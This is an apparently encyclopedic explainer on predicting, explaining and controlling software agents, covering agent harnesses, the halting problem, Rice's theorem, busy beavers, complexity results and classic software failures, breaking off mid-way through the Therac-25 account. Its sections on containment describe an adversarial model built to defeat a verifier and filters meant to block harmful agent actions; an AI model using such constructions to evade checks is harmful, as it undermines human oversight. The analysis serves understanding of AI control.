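# Predictability, explainability and controllability of autonomous software agents

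## What it means to predict, explain and control a program

A program is predictable to the extent that someone can say beforehand what it will do. It is explainable to the extent that someone can give a true and understandable account of why it acted, and controllable to the extent that people can set, steer, stop and undo what it does. All three properties are harder to achieve when the program is an agent, meaning software that receives a goal, chooses and takes actions towards it, and observes the results as it goes.

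Programs were hard to predict, explain and control before artificial intelligence existed. Mathematicians proved in 1936 that no single method can predict everything that programs will do, and the first programmers of the 1940s found that even short programs went wrong. Some of these difficulties cannot be overcome even in principle, some can be reduced by spending more money, and some can be removed by better design.

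### Programs, states and specifications

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. For example, a short script for booking a trip might open a railway's website, look up the 7:10 train on Monday and read the price. If the price is under 400 euros, the script buys the ticket; otherwise it prints an error message and ends. The script's input is whatever reaches it from outside, such as the price on the website. Its state is everything it holds in memory at one moment, including the price it has just read and the line it has reached. As the script runs, it moves from one state to the next.

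The script is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing given the same state and input. Two runs on different days can still end differently, because the railway may have changed the price in between.

A specification states what a program is supposed to do, for instance "buy one ticket that arrives by Tuesday and costs less than 400 euros". Without one, nothing the program does counts as an error. A script that reads a price in Swiss francs as euros carries out its instructions perfectly but still fails its specification. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that general-purpose AI systems have no specification to verify them against, because they have no single task.

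### From a tool to an agent

A route planner could replace the script. It searches the timetables and returns a list of connections with prices, and a person picks one and pays. The planner is a tool, meaning software that returns a result to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent could also replace the script, given only the goal of arriving by Tuesday for under 400 euros. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses travel to make the same distinction. Software that only generates text can draft an itinerary, while an agent also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other appointments. The agent also has to handle surprises. In an example from Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, the best flight is full and the agent must try something else, such as another airline.

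That freedom can be measured by counting the possible courses of action. The script has two, buying and giving up. Suppose the agent can choose among 20 actions at each step, such as searching for trains, searching for flights, opening a page, entering a name, paying or sending an e-mail. Over 10 steps, it has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible courses of action. A program that checked a million of them every second would need about four months to check them all. Over 20 steps, there are about 10²⁶, and the same program would need more than three trillion years.

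Even this count leaves out the different outcomes each action can have. If every action has just two possible outcomes, the 10 steps allow 40¹⁰ histories, about 10¹⁶. Most are senseless, and the agent will never come close to them, but there are still too many to check one by one to rule out a bad history, such as one in which the agent pays twice. The list is finite, so the obstacle is the amount of work, which multiplies with every added step.

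### Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent, as Singapore's government notes in a framework that Raji and Bashir quote. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American that for decades his field has viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as a system that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing. Chess engines and rule-based automation meet this definition. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, instead describe a cluster of properties that systems can have to varying degrees, and they rate an assistant that books flights as moderately agentic.

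Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from between 1995 and 2024 and drew out four dimensions on which agents differ by degree, each scaled from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, which depends on how much the agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals that it must break into many subgoals and balance against each other. Generality is the range of tasks that the agent can do.

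| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (able to operate other software) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the efficacy scale as a rule of thumb. The language models in the table are also old, and Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of such agents as rising rapidly since late 2024. Still, the table shows that a system's efficacy is distinct from its skill and from the range of tasks it can do. AlphaGo mastered its game but has little efficacy, because it can change only the board. A Waymo car can hurt people even though it does only one kind of job.

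A system's profile also depends on its setting. The same language model has a very different profile when it has a web browser and a payment card than when it runs in a chat window, so whoever deploys it can lower its efficacy by withholding the card. Designers have tended instead to turn tools into agents, because an agent acts so that its user doesn't have to.

In *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC reserve "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. By that definition, the trip agent is automated rather than autonomous. Writers on agents usually use the word in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's looser sense.

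### The parts of a language-model agent

Most of today's agents are built around a large language model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes this design. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on text. It takes in a text, called its context, and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The computer draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process. Many models first write intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, which becomes part of the context for the final answer. The settings don't change during use, so the model keeps no memory between conversations unless other software stores notes and puts them back into the context.

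The model by itself only produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, ordinary software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sums up the usual definition as "Agent = model + harness". In an example from *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

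In the trip example, the harness first puts the goal and a list of available actions into the context. The model then writes a short request in an agreed format, naming an action ("search flights") and its details (the city and the date). The harness recognises the format, runs the search and appends the result, which is one flight for 389 euros, with luggage 25 euros extra. The model continues from this longer text. It may write in its chain of thought that the total of 414 euros is over the limit, and then it may request a search for trains. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a request. Throughout, the model receives only its context, and the harness determines what goes into it.

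Engineers call the functions that a harness can run "tools", a different sense of the word from the route planner above. These functions determine what the agent can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 of them into functions that read data, functions that analyse it, and functions that change something outside, such as sending an e-mail or moving money. The last group's share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The paper estimates use from downloads and could not observe whether agents called the functions afterwards, so the figures are more reliable for the trend than for the level of use. Much of the growth came from general-purpose functions that operate a whole browser or computer, which give an agent far more than 20 actions to choose from.

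Gunsilius and colleagues write such an agent as a function, here slightly simplified: Q = A(r, D, Ξ). Q is the result, A the model with its harness and settings, r the instructions, D the data and Ξ all the randomness, mainly from the random draws of words. Because Ξ changes from run to run, the same request can produce different results. In 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tests, it had once got only the branch wrong and once got everything right.

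### Three levels of prediction

Someone may want to predict the trip agent's exact action, for example that it will open the page for the 14:05 flight at the fourth step. They may want to predict a property of its behaviour, such as that it never deletes a file or pays more than 400 euros. Or they may want to predict only the outcome, that the traveller will arrive by Tuesday.

Success at one level does not bring success at the others. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers did not know which move it would make at each turn, but they knew it would try to win, and it won. Conversely, anyone can read off the booking script's next action, but whether the traveller arrives depends on a train that may have sold out.

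Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that no person can precisely predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. The argument applies only to predicting exact actions, and it leaves out the case where someone learns the program's next move by running a copy of it, which takes a computer but no special intelligence.

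A property such as "never deletes a file" covers every possible course of action, so a thousand clean test runs can support it but not prove it, while one bad run refutes it. Sometimes the agent's design can guarantee the property. If the harness offers no function that can delete files, directly or indirectly, the agent cannot delete one. That guarantee no longer holds if the harness adds a function that runs any code the model writes.

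Predictions of outcomes usually come as probabilities, and an average can hide the conditions in which a system fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can tell fairly well whether to set off by checking the map or looking out of the window. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern. An owner would be right to prefer the first pair, and might sensibly accept a slightly lower average to get one of them. Predictability is therefore different from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a survey of expert terminology, points out that failure can itself be predictable. For example, a booking script that breaks whenever the 7:10 is full is unreliable, but its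 owner can predict when they will need to book by hand.

### What an explanation has to do

Explanation, unlike prediction, usually concerns something the program has already done. Suppose the agent has bought a ticket for a night bus trip with two changes, and the traveller asks why. A good answer must be true of the process that led to the purchase, and the traveller must be able to follow it. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, includes both requirements in its four principles for explainable AI.

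The script's few lines meet both demands, because they caused what it did and a person can read them. The route planner's search may be long, but "no cheaper connection in the timetable arrives by Tuesday" is a true summary that anyone can check. An explanation of a language model's behavior may meet only one of the demands. A complete record of the arithmetic that produced each word would be true, but no one could read it. "I chose the bus because it was the cheapest" is easy to read, but would be false if, for instance, the model chose the bus simply because it was the first result on the page. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that a language model can imitate the kind of explanation a person would give without providing the actual one.

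### What control consists of

The traveller can control the trip agent in four ways. They can set limits in advance, for example by loading only 400 euros onto the card. They can steer the agent while it works, for example by telling it halfway through that Wednesday is acceptable. They can stop it, although stopping between two purchases can leave them with a ticket for only the first half of the journey. They can also try to undo what it has done, but whether this works depends less on the program than on the outside world. A simulated booking site can be reset, while a real ticket can be returned only if the railway gives refunds.

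Under ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a controllable system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A harness that displays each payment and waits for approval meets both conditions for payments. Under the same specification, a system is in an "out of control state" when it is in an unsafe state and can no longer receive or execute instructions, which can happen simply because a connection breaks.

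Sources disagree about how far control depends on prediction. ISO/IEC recommends controllability precisely for systems whose workings nobody can fully explain or verify. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* approvingly quotes the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. Distinguishing the levels of prediction reduces this conflict. A person who can stop an agent needs some idea, early enough to act, of what will happen if they don't stop it, but they don't need a forecast of its next mouse click.

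### Where the properties come apart

The prepaid card gives control without much prediction or explanation. Nobody can predict which pages the agent will open or fully explain why it opens them, but the card limits the loss to 400 euros. Conversely, engineers can predict and explain every step of a simple script on a spacecraft that has lost radio contact by reading its code, but they can't change what it does.

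A process can also be predictable without being deterministic. Nobody can predict a single throw of a fair die, but in 95% of series of 6,000 throws, the number of sixes will lie between about 940 and 1,060. This uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the process, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from what the observer does not know. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that ordinary users draw a similar distinction when they talk about software. One reasoned that a system follows rules, so "given a certain input it should always produce the same output".

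A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still be hard to predict. One example is a hash function, a short program that computes a kind of fingerprint for a file. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 binary digits. It is deterministic, its steps are public, and a patient person could carry them out by hand. Yet changing one letter of the file changes about half the digits, and no one knows how to predict which ones without doing the computation. Anyone can still predict a property of the output without running the program, namely that it will have 256 digits.

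If engineers fixed every random draw in the trip agent and every reply from every website, the agent would become deterministic. Like the hash function and unlike the die, it would do the same thing on every run but still be hard to predict. This hardly matters for a hash function, because running it takes a fraction of a second and changes nothing outside the computer. Running the trip agent buys a ticket, so its owner may want to test it first on a copy of the booking site. How well the test predicts the real run depends on how closely the copy matches the real site on the day.

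## Proofs that no method foresees every program's behaviour (1936 onward)

Running a copy of a program shows what it does only until the observer stops watching. If a booking script has searched for an hour without result, it may be about to buy a ticket, or it may be stuck in an endless loop. An observer can confirm by waiting that a program stops, but can never confirm that it runs forever. A better method would read the program's text and determine in advance whether it will stop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such method works for every program, and Alonzo Church independently proved an equivalent result.

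### Turing's halting argument

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops. Turing proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. His proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. In modern terms, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker. It takes the text of any program P and any input x, and it always finishes. It prints "halts" if P stops on x and "runs forever" if P does not.
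2. A program's text is data, so it can serve as an input. Anyone who has Checker can therefore write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and runs Checker on P with P's own text as the input.
3. If Checker prints "halts", D enters an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs forever", D stops at once.
4. Now run D on its own text. If Checker prints "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If Checker prints "runs forever", D stops. Checker is wrong either way.

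Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary programming, so the assumption in step 1 must be false. A faster computer doesn't help. Neither does patching Checker to recognise D and print the right answer, because the patched Checker is a new program, and the same recipe produces a new D on which it fails.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give a version for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They imagine a verifier that reads an AI model's code and reports whether all its outputs are acceptable. An adversary could build a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model then produces an unacceptable output if the verifier passes it, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier fails it.

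### From halting to every other behaviour

The owner of a program usually wants to know more than whether it stops. Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that the same limit applies to almost any question about what programs do.

Suppose the trip agent's owner wants a checker that reads any program and reports whether it will ever delete a file. Take any program P and input x, and write a new program W that does two things in order:

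1. It simulates P on x in a sealed workspace, where P cannot touch any real file.
2. It deletes a file.

W reaches the second step only if P stops, so W deletes a file exactly when P halts on x. A correct deletion checker would therefore determine whether P halts on x by examining W's code, without anyone having to run W. This works for every P and x, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so the deletion checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call this kind of proof a reduction.

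The same proof works if the second step sends an e-mail, pays 500 euros or squares a number instead of deleting a file. For the general case, let F be any program that has the property in question, and let W simulate P on x and then do whatever F does. W behaves like F if P halts, and otherwise like a program that runs forever and produces nothing. If this silent program lacks the property, a checker for the property can distinguish the two cases. If the silent program has the property, as with "never deletes a file", the proof uses the opposite property, because swapping the answers of a checker for one gives a checker for the other. The result is Rice's theorem: whether a program has a given behavioural property is undecidable, unless every program has the property or none does.

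The theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Anyone can likewise check that a harness has no function for deleting files, so guaranteeing that its agent deletes none doesn't require foreseeing what the agent will attempt. The theorem also doesn't cover questions with a time limit. To find out whether a program deletes a file in its first million steps, one can run a sealed copy for that many steps.

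### The same construction applied to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used this construction to argue that people could not safely confine a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They call a superintelligence containable if a control program can block it whenever its actions would harm humans and let it run otherwise. The control program relies on a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running the machine's program R on the state of the world D would harm humans.

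The proof that no working Harm function exists uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm is W with the deletion replaced by harm. It harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem.

The proof is correct, but it only concerns a checker for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program on any input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes this assumption. It argues that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't execute arbitrary programs, and that even a system that could execute them would choose ones that help with its task. Similarly, a person with pencil and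 paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate.

Many of today's agents satisfy the assumption, because their harness runs whatever code the model writes. Rice's theorem is therefore relevant to any filter meant to determine exactly what the code will do by reading it. But the theorem doesn't make the agent uncontainable in the everyday sense. A control program could prevent all harm by blocking every program, or by blocking every program it could not prove harmless. The theorem rules out a control program that blocks all the harmful programs and none of the harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that practical containment must accept some rate of error. Those errors could all be false alarms, in which harmless programs are blocked.

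### Busy beavers and the failure of early prediction

HaltHarm and D were built to defeat a checker, so they don't show whether ordinary small programs are also hard to predict. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that makes it possible to find out.

Radó's game uses Turing machines, the imaginary computers in Turing's proof. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. In Radó's game each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and every cell starts as 0. The machine is always in one of n states, where a state is a mode of the machine and not the whole contents of its memory. Its program is a table, and each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state for one combination of state and symbol. The machine halts when it reaches a combination with no entry. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that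 any n-state machine takes before halting.

Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any n-state machine started on a blank tape halts, by running it for S(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. Therefore no program can compute S(n) for every n, although people can still work out individual values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the values known so far and a formula for the number of possible tables, (4n + 1)²ⁿ.

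| States | Possible tables | Longest run that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 107 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | unknown |

Machines with up to four states stop quickly or not at all, but some with five states run for a long time before stopping. The five-state machine that won a 1983 competition in Dortmund ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran about 350 times as long. Its program fits in a table of ten cells, yet an observer who gave up after 47 million steps would have wrongly concluded that it runs forever.

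A program can also look chaotic for as long as anyone could watch it and still end in a loop. A five-state machine called Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to loop. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 10³⁵ years. Researchers established that the loop exists by mathematical reasoning, since no computer could have run the machine long enough to reach it.

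In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five. The bbchallenge collaboration, mostly amateurs, proved it in 2024 using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They reduced the 16.7 trillion possible tables to 181,385,789 machines by skipping tables that differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never reaches. They then determined whether each machine halts or runs forever.

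No universal method was available, so Blanchard and colleagues describe a series of specialised ones, each able to decide whether machines in a large family halt. None of these methods worked for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. The proof for one of them, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines. Now that 47,176,870 steps has been proved to be the right limit, an ordinary computer can decide whether any five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps.

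The six-state case is still unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* reports that one six-state machine halts after so many steps that nobody could write the number out, even with a digit on every atom in the universe. On 30 October 2026, the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 1,303 undecided machines, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones.

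One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, in effect computes a sequence that starts at 8, with each number one and a half times the one before, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Antihydra halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of the first nine numbers, seven are even and two are odd. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, as in coin tosses, the odd ones will never outnumber the even ones by that much. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 10 to the power of minus 224 million.

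Nobody has proved that the machine runs forever, though. Its rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about repeated arithmetic, and finding S(6) requires settling whether the machine halts. The estimate of its odds of halting treats a deterministic sequence as random, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Blanchard and colleagues note that poor probabilistic models can give a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt.

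### Computations without a shortcut

Undecidability concerns what programs do when their running time has no limit. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram described a related obstacle that also affects programs with a time limit. He called a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to carry out its steps.

Adding a time limit to Turing's argument proves a version of this idea. Suppose a checker always reports correctly whether a program stops within T steps, and always needs far fewer than T steps to do so. Program D, built as before, runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports that D stops in time, D loops forever. If it reports that D does not stop in time, D stops at once, well before step T. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no method of predicting programs in general is always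 much faster than running them.

Wolfram studied irreducibility in cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own and its neighbours' colours. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied that such systems can still be predictable on a larger scale. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly predicted the blocks' next colours without tracking the small details. They found such rules even for an automaton that can carry out any computation.

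Antihydra's sequence shows the same contrast between coarse and fine features. Each number is about one and a half times the last, so a pocket calculator is enough to find that the number reached after 1,000 steps has 177 digits. But no known formula gives that number's parity (whether it is odd or even) without working through the sequence, and whether Antihydra halts depends on the parity of the numbers in the sequence.

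*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be irreducible and therefore unpredictable. That conclusion is too broad, because irreducibility can prevent someone from forecasting each action in advance, but it doesn't rule out forecasting a property or an outcome. Whether such a forecast is possible depends on the property and has to be settled case by case.

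### What the theorems leave possible

Turing and Rice showed that no single checker can work for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that counts down from ten and then stops clearly halts. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have proved properties of much larger programs, including an operating system.

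The behaviour of some individual programs is hard to prove, however. Logicians have built a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that this machine runs forever would need stronger axioms. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine halts only if the conjecture is false, so proving whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

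Software engineers rarely write such programs by accident, because they usually have a reason to expect each part of a program to work. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow observes that this advantage disappears with neural networks. People knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least were supposed to work, but with a neural network they can mostly only examine its inputs and outputs, as with an arbitrary Turing machine. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular network, but anyone attempting one has much less to start from.

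**Finite memory.** The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is limited, unlike the tape of a Turing machine. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If a deterministic program receives no further input and is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker therefore only has to run the program for 2ⁿ steps, but even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. For an agent, the checker would also have to follow every possible reply from the outside world.

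Gumbau Mezquita also objects that, although each finite machine may be checkable by itself, a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can confirm every true statement about all finite machines at once. This would matter for an agent that rewrites its own code, since a proof about one version may not hold for the next. However, the theorem applies only if the machines can be of any size. If the designers cap the memory, the number of possible versions is finite, and the obstacle is again the amount of work needed to check them. Designers could also let the agent adopt only changes that come with a checkable proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions work, but he thinks they sacrifice generality.

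**Cautious analysis.** An analyser can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by sometimes declining to answer. For example, it could approve only programs that contain no command for deleting files, directly or through other programs they call. It would never approve a program that deletes a file, but it would reject a harmless program whose delete command runs only under a condition that is never true, such as "if 1 = 2".

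More refined analysers work in the same way, and the busy beaver proof relied heavily on them. Most of the proof's methods for showing that a machine never halts describe a set of situations that is larger than the set the machine reaches but easier to handle. The machine can never halt if this larger set includes the starting situation but no halting one, and every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set. These methods don't need to establish which of the situations the machine will visit. One method of this kind decided more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that do not fall into simple loops.

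The drawback is false alarms, which are a bigger problem for some programs than for others. A company can ask a programmer to rewrite a rejected script more transparently. An agent that writes a new script for every task would have to pass the analysis each time, and a strict analyser might reject much of its useful work.

**Restricted languages.** A programming language can also guarantee that every program written in it halts, by fixing the number of times each loop repeats before it starts and by not letting programs call themselves.

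Such a language cannot express everything that computers can do. Suppose its programs turn whole numbers into whole numbers and are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Consider the task "take n, run program n on the input n, and add 1 to the result". It always finishes, but no program in the language performs it, because for every n its result differs from that of program n on the input n. Most practical software does not need the missing programs. For example, a booking script that gives up after 50 attempts is usually better than one that could try forever.

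### Agents built from parts that halt

Melo and colleagues base a proposal for AI on these exceptions. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, and conclude that designers should start with a small set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and infinitely many such systems are possible.

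Halting is the easiest property to secure. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed sequence of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs to determine whether every output is acceptable. Since this would take far too long, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter, in which a judge function examines each output and its input. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default instead. As long as the network and the judge both halt, every output that leaves the system satisfies the judge.

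This lets the trip agent's owner guarantee some properties. To block any payment that would bring the total above 400 euros, a judge needs only a running total and some arithmetic. It must track the total because the limit on single payments would allow two payments of 300 euros each, which together cost 600. The agent as a whole also needs a limit on its number of steps, because each run of the neural network halts but the loop in the harness could otherwise call the network forever.

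The guarantee depends on how well the judge is defined. No one can write a simple function that decides whether a ticket suits the traveller or whether an e-mail will offend its recipient, because the answer depends on facts outside the computer. Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and they leave it to others. Their proposal therefore avoids the impossible task of verifying any system, but it still requires someone to specify what the system should do, which is difficult.

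### The cost of finite checking

For programs with limited memory or running time, the remaining question is how much work a check must take. Many such checks can be rewritten as a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables or their opposites and requires at least one of them to be true. For example, engineers can translate "can this program reach a bad state within 50 steps?" into 3-SAT by using variables to represent the bits of memory at each step.

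The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of values for n variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method takes exponential time in the worst case, needing at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c greater than zero. Researchers have not proved it, but for a quarter of a century they have used it to argue that many other problems must also be slow to solve.

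The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had found a refutation, and released a machine-checked proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's running time as 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), leaving out constants and less important factors. As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it ten days earlier without human input.

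The refutation removes an argument that finite checking must be slow, but it does not make any real check faster. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from the method's settings that it still tries every combination when a problem has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store a problem large enough for the method to do better. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

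He also notes that no one has settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer is yes, 3-SAT has such a method too, although it might also be useless in practice. The stopwatch version of Turing's argument holds either way, because it doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

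All these results concern the worst case, and real problems are often easier. Computational Complexity points out that current tools can solve many practical instances of 3-SAT and similar problems, so a proof that a problem is hard in the worst case is no longer a reason to give up on it. An engineer who wants to know whether a program can reach a bad state within 50 steps may get an answer in seconds or wait days without one, and often has to run the solver to find out which.

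## Why short deterministic programs stay wrong, and what proof can do (1946 onward)

Ordinary programs are usually far easier to analyse than the machines in these proofs, but programmers still get them wrong. The standard example is binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. It is deterministic, takes about a dozen lines, and can be specified in one sentence. According to the programmer Jon Bentley, it first appeared in print in 1946, but the first version that worked for lists of every length did not appear until 1962. Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) showed that nearly all the versions in use, including one that Bentley had proved correct, still contained an error.

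### An average that comes out negative

Suppose a railway stores its ticket numbers in ascending order and a program has to find one of them. Binary search compares the wanted number with the one in the middle of the list. If the wanted number is larger, it can only be in the second half, so the program discards the first half and looks at the middle of what remains. Each comparison halves the list, so 30 comparisons are enough for a billion numbers.

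Binary search is a simple idea, but its details are easy to get wrong. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* presents five plausible versions and shows that they all fail. One runs forever when searching for 1 in the list 0, 0, because it keeps choosing the same middle position. Another misses the only number in a list of one, and a third reads past the end of the list. These versions work on many lists, so a programmer who tries a few examples may not notice the errors.

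The error Bloch reported is in the line that finds the middle of the remaining list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. The arithmetic is correct, but many programs store a whole number in 32 binary digits (bits), and the largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,300,000,000, the sum should be 2,500,000,000. The computer keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here has the same effect as subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296), so the sum comes out as −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, and no list has an item at that position. In the programming language Java, the program then stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

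This overflow needs a list of about a billion items, a length Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s, when Bentley published his version. Bloch had written the same line for Java's standard library, where it stayed unchanged for about nine years before lists grew long enough for it to break someone's program.

One repair is to halve the distance between the ends and add the result to the lower end, which gives 1,200,000,000 + 50,000,000 = 1,250,000,000. Bloch proposed another repair for C, but it was also faulty. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed out that the C standard does not define the result when such a sum overflows.

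Binary search went wrong because computer arithmetic differs from mathematical arithmetic, and because programmers overlooked certain inputs. Programs can also fail because of timing, when the result depends on which of two events happens first, or because their specification doesn't match what people wanted. Investigators found all four kinds of error in two disasters of the 1980s and 1990s.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

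The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that it gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, and this beam was about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so the main danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

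Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The software consisted of several tasks that ran side by side and shared memory, and the accident happened in these steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake. One task read the letter, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
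2. The operator noticed the mistake and changed the letter to "e" for electrons before the 8 seconds were over.
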